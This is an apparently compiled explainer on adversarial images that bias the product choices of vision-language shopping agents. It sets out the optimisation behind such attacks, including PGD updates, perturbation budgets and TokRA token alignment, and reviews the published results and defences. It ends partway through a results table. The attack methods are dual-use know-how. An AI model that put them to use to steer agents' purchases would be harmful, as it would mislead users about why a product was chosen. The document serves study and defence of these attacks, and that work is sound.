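# Adversarial Images that Bias the Choices of AI Agents

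## How AI agents choose among images

An AI shopping agent is a program that searches a shop, compares what it finds and picks something for its user. Many agents run on a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to change how a model responds to it. For example, a seller might alter a product photo so that agents pick the product more often.

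Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a plain white T-shirt. The shop's results page shows five suitable shirts with similar prices and ratings. The agent takes a screenshot, compares the five and puts one in the basket. An agent with no bias would pick each shirt one time in five. But one seller has changed the pixel values of its photo by about 3% at most. The photo still shows the shirt that the seller ships, and a person scrolling past sees nothing odd. But the agent's model now represents the photo as closer to an idea such as "best choice", and the agent may pick that shirt far more often than the other four. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) built a similar mock webshop with five products and one altered picture, although their attack targets the model's attention and doesn't use a phrase such as "best choice".

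### The selection step

An altered photo matters at the step where a shopping agent chooses a product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) isolates that step in a simulator. The agent opens a mock shop, takes a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, and gets a prompt to find, for example, a good stapler for a typical person. It explains its reasoning and then calls a function that adds one product to the cart. Other agents receive more than a screenshot. The agent in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gets a description of its role, the screenshot with and without labelled boxes around the items, a parsed list of the elements on screen, and the user's request. The photo is therefore one input among several, along with price, rating and description.

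Experiments on altered images report a selection rate, the share of trials in which the agent chooses the attacker's candidate. They compare it with a clean baseline, the rate for the same candidate with its original image. The unaltered candidates shown beside it are called distractors. The baseline often differs from an even split, such as one in five or one in eight. Allouah and colleagues found that some staplers were never chosen, and that among eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%.

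An agent's choice also depends on where a product appears on the page. Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard choice model, in which each product *j* has a utility *U*ⱼ and the agent picks it with probability exp(*U*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.22 to a product's utility, making it about 3.4 times as likely to be picked as an identical product directly below it. The same factor was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the leftmost column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top. These are 2025 models, and the specific preferences have probably changed since. A selection rate of 40%, for example, still means little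 unless the experimenter has shuffled the positions and measured how often the agent picks the same product with its original photo.

Some agents choose from product data without seeing images, so an altered photo cannot influence them. Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests with a plain ranked list of product data and no images, and the position effects persisted.

The public can now use AI agents that buy things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced in November that the company's personal agents could pay for purchases, at first for Pro subscribers in the US. Google had let eligible US shoppers buy through Gemini since January, according to TechRadar's *Google is going all-out on "agentic shopping" with new AI ecommerce tools*. Meta's Muse agent has over 10 million users, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, but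 DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents. The evidence on manipulated images comes from experiments. Seip and Hein used their mock shop, and Jiang and colleagues used movie posters and a set of self-contained benchmark sites. Neither experiment shows that a seller has tried this on a live marketplace. OpenAI's wallet requires a security check for every purchase, which protects the user's money better than it prevents a biased choice. The shirt that the user approves is real and fits the request, and nothing about it shows why the agent rejected the other four.

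### CLIP and the joint embedding space

The idea that a photo can lie near a phrase comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. The vectors have 512 to 1,024 numbers, depending on the version of CLIP.

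Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths and ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). In a simplified example with invented numbers, a photo has the vector (2, 1, 2), the caption "a white T-shirt" has (1, 2, 2), and the phrase "best choice" has (2, −2, 1). Each vector has length 3. The dot product of the photo and the caption is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. The similarity between the photo and "best choice" is (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or 0.44. If an edit to the pixels moved the photo's vector to (2, 0, 2), both similarities would be 0.71, and the photo would be as close to "best choice" as to a description of what it shows. An attacker wants to move an image's vector in this way toward a chosen phrase or example picture, called the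 target concept.

To make related pictures and texts point the same way in the first place, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. Training goes through these pairs in large batches. In a batch of *N* pairs there are *N* × *N* ways to put an image with a text, and only *N* of them are real. The networks learn to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and to lower that of the rest. Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity of image *i* and text *j*. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is then

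$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

For each image, the model must pick out the matching text from all the texts in the batch, and for each text it must pick out the matching image. Each fraction in the loss is the probability the model assigns to the correct match, and the loss is small when those probabilities are close to 1. The task is hard because Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so there are 32,767 wrong options for each image or text.

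The temperature τ, which is trained along with the networks, sets how much a difference in cosine similarity counts. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. At that cap, raising a text's cosine similarity by 0.01 multiplies its weight in the test by about 2.7, so small changes in angle can be meaningful.

This training produces a joint embedding space, in which images and texts with related meaning lie close together. CLIP can sort pictures into categories for which it had no labelled examples, by embedding the name of each category and picking the one nearest to the picture. The text encoder returns a vector for any phrase, including phrases that name no object, so "best choice" also has a position in the space. That position depends on the sort of pictures that carried similar words on the web, rather than on anyone's design.

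### From pixels to a click

A VLM uses the image half of such a system and feeds its output to a language model. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, is typical, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) briefly describes how it processes an image. The model cuts the image into small square patches. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, combining information from different patches as it does so. A small network called the projector (Qwen's developers call it a merger) converts these vectors to the format that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors enter the language model's context in the same way as the embeddings of text tokens, which are words or word fragments. The language model then writes its output one token at a time, attending to both image and text. For a shopping agent, the output might be some reasoning followed by a click at certain coordinates.

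*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 resizes an image to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, while InternVL3.5 uses 1,024 patches for an image of 448 by 448. Some models then reduce this number. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that compresses each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into a single visual token. In a screenshot of an online shop, the seller's photo supplies only a few of these tokens.

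The language model receives the image only through the vision encoder. According to *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the encoder determines what visual information the language model can use. An edit that misleads the encoder therefore reaches the language model as ordinary visual evidence, and a more capable language model does not automatically correct for it.

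However, a VLM processes images differently from CLIP. CLIP's loss compares one vector per image with one vector per text, whereas a VLM's language model receives hundreds or thousands of patch vectors and never computes the cosine similarity between a photo and the words "best choice". Qwen3-VL differs even more, because it also feeds features from three levels of its encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Only experiments can show how much of a shift that an attacker measures in CLIP's space remains after this processing.

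The encoders have also changed. LLaVA-1.5, an influential open VLM of 2023, joined a CLIP encoder to a language model with a two-layer projector, according to *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026). Many current models use other encoders. SigLIP, a Google successor to CLIP, replaces the multiple-choice test with a separate yes-or-no judgment on whether each image and text belong together. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 adds further training tasks, including predicting hidden parts of the image, and Apple's AIMv2 learns by generating image patches and text in sequence. Qwen3-VL's developers started from SigLIP 2 and continued training it, first alone and then together with the language model. Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP-style encoder, and InternVL3.5 uses one from a separate family, InternViT.

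It is debatable how much these encoders differ from CLIP. Encoders that learn by matching images to language remain the dominant choice, according to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), so they resemble CLIP even where the loss and the weights differ. This similarity matters because many attackers compute their edits on CLIP itself. Jiang and colleagues base their method on the assumption that VLMs use encoders with similar architecture and training data, which becomes less reliable the more a model's encoder differs from CLIP.

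### The budget, the box and the seller

An adversarial perturbation is the pattern of changes that an attacker adds to an image. Most papers limit it with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most that any one pixel value may change. A digital photo usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so the attacker may alter all 150,528 values in a photo of 224 by 224 pixels.

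Seip and Hein set ε to 8/255. By their count, other attacks on VLMs and agents use between 8/255 and 16/255, while earlier work on image classifiers and similar models went as low as 1/255. They argue that at 8/255 people notice nothing or, at most, think the photo is low quality. That is a reasonable guess about most photos, but ε only limits how much the pixel values change, and what people notice also depends on the picture. The same change is easier to see on a plain white background than on a patterned fabric.

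How an attacker finds the right changes to an image depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which give, for every pixel value at once, the direction of change that would raise the attacker's score and how steeply the score would rise. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read answers. The attacker therefore usually computes the edit on a surrogate, an open model they can inspect, and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model. Some private models fall between these two cases. Seip and Hein need white-box access to compute their attack, but they point out that Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL are open models whose licences permit commercial use. If a company fine-tunes one of them and keeps the result private, a seller can still download the weights it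 started from.

The seller controls only its own photo and text, not the shop's page, its place in the grid, the rivals that appear beside it or the agent's model. The two papers' assumptions about the seller differ slightly. In Seip and Hein's paper, the seller alters only the image and knows the general layout of the page. In Jiang and colleagues' paper, the seller can also rewrite its description, without false claims, and can see users' requests and the agent's final answers. Access to the answers is a generous assumption, since a marketplace does not normally show a seller what a stranger's agent replied, but a determined seller could come close to it by running a public agent on copies of its own listing.

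A seller can sometimes gain market share by editing only the product description. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model rivals' sales data and had it rewrite product descriptions. A single round of minor edits raised the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping agent, though only a quarter of the experiments showed a significant gain. Unlike adversarial changes to a photo, these edits require no gradient computation and leave no hidden change for the seller to explain if the shop finds it.

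## How small pixel changes move an image toward a target concept

An attacker starts from the original photo *x* and searches for a perturbation δ, which holds one small number to add to each pixel value. The image encoder *f* turns the altered photo into the vector *f*(*x* + δ). The target concept also has a vector, *t*, which the attacker gets by running a phrase or an example picture through the matching encoder. The attacker's problem is then

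$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

where *d* is the number of pixel values, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The expression ‖δ‖∞ means the largest change to any single value, so the first condition is the perturbation budget. The second keeps every value within the range that an image file can store.

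### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the best δ, because the encoder is a deep network with millions of parameters, so attackers search for it in small steps. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to make image classifiers give wrong answers, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard attack for testing defences. To reach a chosen concept, the attacker applies the same procedure to the cosine similarity and repeats the update

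$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\cos(f(x+\delta),t)\big)\Big)$$

In each round's forward pass, the attacker runs the current photo through the encoder and computes its similarity to the target. A backward pass then gives the gradient ∇, with one entry for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, and the attacker moves every value by the same small step α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range.

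With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 1/255, for example, a red value of 120 climbs to 128 in eight rounds if its gradient stays positive, and the projection then holds it there. If the gradient turns negative after the fifth round because the rest of the image has changed, the value starts to fall from 125.

Ignoring the size of the gradient and using only its sign suits this kind of budget, which limits each pixel value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how far the others can change, so the attacker gains by moving every value as far as the budget permits, including those with a weak effect.

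The fast gradient sign method, a simpler predecessor of PGD, takes a single step of size ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the method and reported that one classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. PGD takes many smaller steps and can start from a random point within the budget. The starting point seems to matter little. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several small test images, and the final scores clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They used small classifiers of digits and tiny photos, so this is only indirect evidence about a modern VLM.

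Moving an image toward a target concept takes little computation. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, ran 100 steps against a CLIP model in about 0.6 seconds per photo on one Nvidia A100 processor. Forcing a VLM to write particular words takes longer. *AdPO* (2025) reports that 10,000 steps of a PGD variant against LLaVA-1.5 succeeded every time at 4/255 when the model used its ordinary CLIP encoder. That is still a modest amount of computation for a seller with a few photos to alter.

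### Why tiny changes are enough

Write *g*ᵢ for the gradient of the similarity with respect to pixel value *i*. For small changes, the similarity moves by approximately the sum of each gradient times its change:

$$\Delta\;\approx\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}g_i\,\delta_i\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|g_i|$$

The attacker reaches the upper limit by giving every δᵢ the size ε and the same sign as *g*ᵢ, so that every term in the sum is positive.

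Suppose, for illustration, that the similarity has a gradient of magnitude 0.0001 for each of the 150,528 values in a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, and that ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value by ε moves the similarity by only about 0.000003. If every value changes by ε in the direction that raises the similarity, the total increase is about 150,528 × 0.0001 × 0.031, or 0.47. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is only about 0.001 because it grows with the square root of the number of values. The aligned changes are therefore √150,528 ≈ 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size. This is why a model can ignore ordinary camera noise and still respond strongly to an edit that looks like noise to a person.

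In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a wide class of untrained classifiers, the attacker's reach grows in proportion to √*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the image. It would grow in proportion to *d* if the gradient of each value stayed the same as images grew. But developers usually start a network with smaller weights when each neuron has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√*d*, to keep its signals from growing too large. The gradients shrink by the same factor, which leaves growth of √*d*. Doubling the width and height of a picture gives four times as many values and, on this account, twice the reach. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training, although stronger penalties on large gradients weakened it. They didn't study CLIP or VLMs, but the sum above applies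 to any network with usable gradients.

### Where the linear picture fails

The calculation assumes that the gradients stay fixed, but they change as the picture changes, and the cosine similarity can't exceed 1 however large the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations match the original gradient less as the budget grows, and some point partly against it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave as one linear function within a small region of inputs and as another in the next region. The paper found that an original image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

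The 2019 paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial images, which seems too strong. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that first-order predictions closely matched the measured damage. Both findings can hold, because crossing a boundary may change the gradient only slightly. Small pixel changes can still move an image a long way because their effects add up in the linear sum. One large step along the first gradient usually overshoots because the gradient changes at the boundaries, so PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

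In an early attack on a joint embedding space, most of the movement toward the target concept came from the first few units of pixel budget. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked ImageBind, an encoder from Meta that places images, text and sound in one space. They paired each of 100 photos with the label of an unrelated object and used PGD to raise the cosine similarity between the two. The average similarity was 0.09 before the edit and 0.57 at a budget of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. A straight line through those two points would pass 1, the maximum possible similarity, before the budget reached 2/255. The measured values flattened out, reaching 0.87 at 4/255, 0.92 at 8/255 and 0.96 at 16/255.

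These edits also changed what other programs did with the vectors. When ImageBind sorted the photos by the nearest label, it chose the attacker's label for 93% of them at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. When an image generator was given the 16/255 vectors, a separate classifier assigned its pictures to the target 64% of the time. By comparison, the generator drew a recognisable version of the real object from the vectors of unaltered photos 42% of the time. Zhang, Jha and colleagues did not attack the generator itself. They call such edits task-agnostic because an attacker who controls the vector doesn't need to know anything about the program that will use it.

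Thermal images were harder to move, reaching a similarity of only 0.42 at 16/255. Zhang, Jha and colleagues suggest that this is partly because thermal images have one channel instead of three, which leaves fewer values to change. That fits the argument from dimension, but thermal images were also much less similar to their correct labels to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer values.

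### The gap between images and texts

In ImageBind, an unaltered photo and its correct label had an average similarity of only 0.29, while the attack produced a similarity of 0.96 with a false label. Correct pairs score this low because of how contrastive encoders are trained. CLIP's loss only compares similarities within a batch, so if they all rose or fell by the same constant, the constant would cancel in each fraction and the loss would stay the same. Training therefore does little to bring an image and its caption close together, as long as every other caption is further away.

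*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that CLIP places images and texts in two separate regions of the space, and named this separation the modality gap. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, which puts them all on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two groups are 0.82 apart. Each group is also tightly packed. In CLIP's image encoder, the average cosine similarity between two arbitrary photos was 0.47. A photo can therefore be closer to an unrelated photo than to a correct description of itself.

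Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues found that networks with random weights already squeeze their outputs into narrow cones, and that two encoders start in different cones, which contrastive training then keeps apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation in which the gap appeared even after the differences at the start of training were removed, which suggests that the contrastive loss causes it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, such as too little training and an imbalance of information between pictures and captions, and notes that narrowing the gap in a finished model can make it worse at its tasks. The gap seems to persist in common practice, as *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still reports that CLIP-style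 models often have it.

Because of the gap, text is an odd target to move an image toward. PGD can move a photo's vector toward that of the phrase "best choice", but the closer it gets, the further it moves from the region where real photos lie.

### Text targets, image targets and negative targets

To measure this drawback, Zhao and colleagues paired photos with unrelated sentences from a captioning dataset and altered each photo in two ways, both at 8/255. The first raised the photo's similarity to the target sentence, so *t* in the notation above comes from the text encoder. The second raised its similarity to a picture of the sentence made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so *t* comes from the image encoder.

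On the CLIP model attacked directly, the text target looked far better than the generated-picture target. The unaltered photos had a similarity of 0.14 to the target sentence, and generated pictures that actually showed what the sentence described had 0.31. Photos altered toward a generated picture reached 0.30, while photos altered toward the text reached 0.57, well above the generated pictures themselves.

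The order reversed when Zhao and colleagues gave the photos to other models and asked what they showed. They scored each answer by its similarity to the target sentence, again using CLIP's text encoders. For MiniGPT-4, an open VLM of 2023, the score was 0.42 with the original photo, 0.44 with the text target and 0.52 with the image target. For UniDiffuser the three scores were 0.40, 0.66 and 0.70. LLaVA barely moved at all, from 0.39 to 0.40 with either target. (The paper's text-target scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals on every encoder, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

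Zhao and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the text target exploits quirks of one encoder. The modality gap suggests a more specific version of this explanation. Moving a photo toward another picture keeps it in the part of embedding space where real pictures lie, which other models have learned to interpret, whereas moving it toward a text takes it where no real photo lies, and there is no reason to expect models with different weights to interpret it the same way. This problem arises mainly when an edit must transfer to another model. Zhang, Jha and colleagues used text targets throughout and got excellent results when they attacked the encoder that the later program used.

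A seller's choice of target also depends on what it wants to express. A seller can easily write "best choice" as a text target, but the idea is hard to show in an image. To use an image target, the seller would need a picture that agents already treat as a good choice, such as a photo of a product they often pick, and the edit might then copy the product along with its appeal.

An attacker can add negative targets, which are concepts that the photo should move away from. In one of their attacks, Zhang, Jha and colleagues combine the two aims. With *c*(*y*) for the cosine similarity between the altered photo and text *y*, the attacker minimises

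$$-\,c(y_{\text{target}})+\log\sum_{y\in\text{negatives}}e^{\,c(y)}$$

The first term pulls the photo toward the target, and the second grows when the photo is close to any of the unwanted texts. The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, but that would reward closeness to the unwanted texts, which is the opposite of what the paper describes. The formula resembles CLIP's own training loss. It suits programs that compare several labels and choose the nearest, because the target only has to be closer to the photo than the other labels are.

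A negative target alone gives much less control, because an image can move away from "cheap" or "poor quality" in countless directions, most of which lead nowhere near "good value". Zhang, Jha and colleagues make this point about earlier attacks on contrastive encoders, which drove an image away from its original position without controlling where it ended up.

Even with a well-chosen target, shifting an image's single summary vector may barely change many of the patch vectors that a VLM uses. *Replace-then-Perturb* (2024) gives the example of a photo of an apple edited toward "a baseball". The VLM called the object a baseball, but its answers to follow-up questions were no longer consistent with one another. *Chain of Attack* (2024) found that large VLMs were much easier to mislead into some wrong answer than to steer to a chosen one. So in 2024, attackers could often get a VLM to misname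 an object but had difficulty making it describe a different scene consistently.

### TokRA: replacing every visual token

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (September 2026) address this problem with token-level representation alignment (TokRA), which changes the vectors that enter the language model until they resemble those of a different picture. They tested it mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. That model has four streams of visual tokens, made up of the projector's main output and the features from three intermediate levels of the encoder.

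The attacker resizes the source image (the one to alter) and the target image to the same dimensions, so that token number *i* covers the same patch of both. TokRA then maximises the average similarity between tokens in the same position, over all *N* positions and all four streams:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\;f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

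Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar use a slightly different search from PGD, writing the perturbation as ε·tanh(*u*), where *u* can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation never exceeds the budget and needs no projection. They run 500 steps of a standard optimiser from the unaltered image, then round the result to 8-bit pixel values. Their largest images have about half a million pixels, or 1.6 million values to adjust, ten times as many as the photo in the calculation above.

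Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used a stricter test than the similarity scores of Zhao and colleagues, which can be high even when an answer mentions the original object alongside the target. They took 469 pairs of everyday photos from 102 categories and asked the model separate questions about each altered photo, each in a new conversation. They counted a complete replacement only if the model named the target as the main object, said yes when asked whether the target was present, and said no when asked whether the original object was. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, judged the answers.

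| Budget | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

As the allowed pixel change grows, the target appears in Qwen3-VL's answers well before the source disappears from them. At 2/255, the model confirmed the target in 35.0% of pairs but completely replaced the source in only 8.7%. Complete replacement reached 72% at 16/255. Some of the confirmations at 2/255 were probably not caused by the attack. Under a much weaker attack in the same paper, at 1/255, the model confirmed the target in about 8% of pairs but almost never named it.

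The paper compares TokRA with an attack on the model's output, which adjusts the photo until the model answers "What is the main object in this image?" with the target word. At 4/255, that attack got the model to name the target slightly more often than TokRA did. But its rate of complete replacement stayed around 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, because the model's answers often still confirmed that the source was there. Its objective does nothing to remove the source, whereas in TokRA each token that moves toward the target picture also moves away from the original.

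The weaker attack was an adapted version of PA-Attack, an earlier method that targets the vision encoder. Although it was aimed at the target picture, it mainly removed the source concept. At 16/255, it got Qwen3-VL to deny the source in 31% of pairs but to name the target in fewer than 1%, and it never achieved a complete replacement. An attack can evidently erase one concept without installing another. However, this version was at a serious disadvantage against TokRA at low budgets, because its step size was 4/255, which equaled or exceeded the whole budget in three of the five tests.

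It is less clear that TokRA works because it aligns every token. In a further test at 4/255, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar got 50.1% complete replacement by aligning only the three intermediate streams, compared with 38.2% for the full method and 12.6% for the main stream alone. All four streams share one pixel budget, so aligning the main stream may leave less of it for the other three. The intermediate streams are a recent addition to VLMs, and in Qwen3-VL they seem to be easier to attack. They can't be essential to the attack, because Qwen2.5-VL lacks them and was about equally vulnerable.

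Video needed even smaller pixel changes than still images. The researchers used 128 pairs of five-second clips and altered the ten frames that Qwen3-VL samples from each. With a budget of 1/255, they achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of pairs and confirmation of the target in 70.3%. The same budget produced almost no complete replacements on still images, and they don't know why. The larger number of tokens in video doesn't explain the difference, since varying the number of sampled frames from four to twenty had little effect. The clips came from a different dataset than the photos, which may account for part of it.

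### Blended descriptions

When the replacement is incomplete, the model usually describes a single scene with parts of both pictures instead of reporting a conflict. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar call this semantic fusion. In one example, they altered a photo of a dog toward a picture of a tabby cat, and Qwen3-VL described the cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog photo. In another, they altered a film scene toward a clip of someone peeling potatoes, and the model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, in the film's outdoor setting and with the film's watermark. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appears in neither clip. At 4/255, 42.4% of the image pairs ended in partial replacement, where the model confirmed the target but failed to name it, still acknowledged the source, or both.

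For a seller, a blend is arguably more useful than a complete replacement, because an agent that has to buy a white T-shirt will skip a listing it mistakes for a cat. The agent must still recognise the shirt but also see in it some quality that it favours. TokRA swaps objects, and its tests include no choice between products. They show how far an attacker can change a model's description, but not whether an edit toward "best choice" would work as well.

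### What TokRA leaves out

The low budgets depend on favorable conditions. TokRA is a white-box attack, and Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar didn't require the edits to transfer to another model. They also fed the files to the model without compression or resizing. They acknowledge that their budgets reflect what the substitution alone requires, not what a deployable attack would require. On LLaVA-1.5, the method failed to converge within 500 steps. They relied on a single AI judge and didn't check its verdicts against human ones, although yes-or-no answers leave fairly little room for error.

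Online shops make most of these conditions hard to meet. A marketplace typically resizes and recompresses the photos that sellers upload, and an agent that works from screenshots receives the photo smaller and at an arbitrary position on the page. TokRA matches tokens patch by patch, so even a shift of a few pixels would put parts of the edit in the wrong patches. A seller would have to compute the edit using a model of the whole page, and would probably need larger pixel changes for it to still work.

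Compression can disrupt these attacks, but not reliably. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues saved their altered photos as JPEG files, the attack's success rate on ImageBind fell from 100% to 5%. They then included an approximation of JPEG when computing the gradient, and the new edits succeeded 88% of the time after compression. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later defence that uses generative models to redraw the input, which cut the success of this kind of attack on ImageBind to nearly zero.

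## Imperceptible edits, visible persuasion and text hidden in images

In the strict sense, an edit is imperceptible if people who see the original and altered pictures side by side can't pick out the altered one more often than by guessing. Staying within a pixel budget doesn't establish this. The result depends on the picture, the screen, the viewing distance and the time allowed, and a reliable test needs many trials. If people's true success rate is 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, a test with 100 comparisons will fail to detect the difference about three times in four.

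A seller's edit only has to leave a photo in which nobody notices anything odd, because shoppers never see the original. Some papers use an even weaker standard and call an image "natural" or "plausible" if it looks like an ordinary photo, even one that plainly differs from the original, so a completely new photo would qualify.

### Pixel bounds, LPIPS and human viewers

The pixel bound is easy to check, but it ignores how the changes are arranged. Suppose a seller takes a product photo with a pure white background and lowers the pixel values from 255 to 247 inside the outline of the word "best". This edit stays within a budget of 8/255. On a typical screen the letters give off about 7% less light than the white around them, and in good conditions people can see an edge at a difference of about 1%, so many shoppers could read the word. The bound also rules out some edits that nobody notices.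 If the seller shifts a photo sideways by one pixel, some values along sharp edges change by 200 or more, far beyond any usual budget.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), a measure from 2018, tries to come closer to human judgement. It passes both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the features that the network computes at several layers:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(y^{l}_{hw}-y'^{\,l}_{hw}\big)\big\|^2$$

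Here *y* and *y*′ are the feature vectors of the two pictures at layer *l* and position (*h*, *w*), scaled to length 1, and *H*ₗ and *W*ₗ are the height and width of the layer. The weights *w*ₗ come from a large set of human judgements about which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. A one-pixel shift usually counts much less under LPIPS than under a pixel bound, because the features depend more on edges and textures than on exact pixel values.

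LPIPS averages over positions, so a new number on a label or a small added logo barely raises the distance, although any reader would spot it. LPIPS is also a neural network, so many tiny pixel changes can add up in it as they do in CLIP, and an edit that no person can see may produce a large distance.

In *TRAP*, Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025) use LPIPS as one of three terms in the loss that their attack minimises. The attack can therefore make a more visible change if that moves the picture closer to the target text. They note that LPIPS allows a picture's meaning to drift while its textures and colours still look right locally. They call their edits "human-imperceptible" but report no test with people, and how natural the pictures look is disputed.

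Jiang and colleagues also describe their edits as imperceptible to human observers, but tested this only with GPT-4.1. When told that one of eight listings was manipulated, the model identified the one with the altered image 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. People might do better or worse than the model. Seip and Hein rely on their pixel budget to keep the changes hidden. The study with the fullest evidence from human viewers used visible edits.

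### Persuasion that people can see

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) measured how much visible changes in presentation can shift a VLM's choices. The study used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, booking a hotel and hiring a job candidate. The job candidates were computer-generated people. Google's image-editing model Nano Banana redrew each picture according to written instructions, the simplest of which was to make the picture more appealing without changing the object itself.

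The researchers then searched for better instructions. Their own method, Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), starts with two edited versions of a picture. Three judges, all Gemini 3 Flash with different prompts, compare the two in both orders, and a vote counts only if the judge picks the same picture each time. The judges also explain what would have made the losing picture win. A language model turns their comments into several new instructions, the editor draws a picture from each, and the best picture replaces the loser. The search runs for 10 to 30 rounds and stops early if the votes split about evenly.

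Nine VLMs then chose between pairs of versions, again seeing each pair in both orders. Each figure in the table is the average probability that a VLM chose that version over each of the other two, so 0.5 means no advantage and each row adds up to about 1.5.

| Chooser | Original | Generic edit | CVPO edit |
|---|---|---|---|
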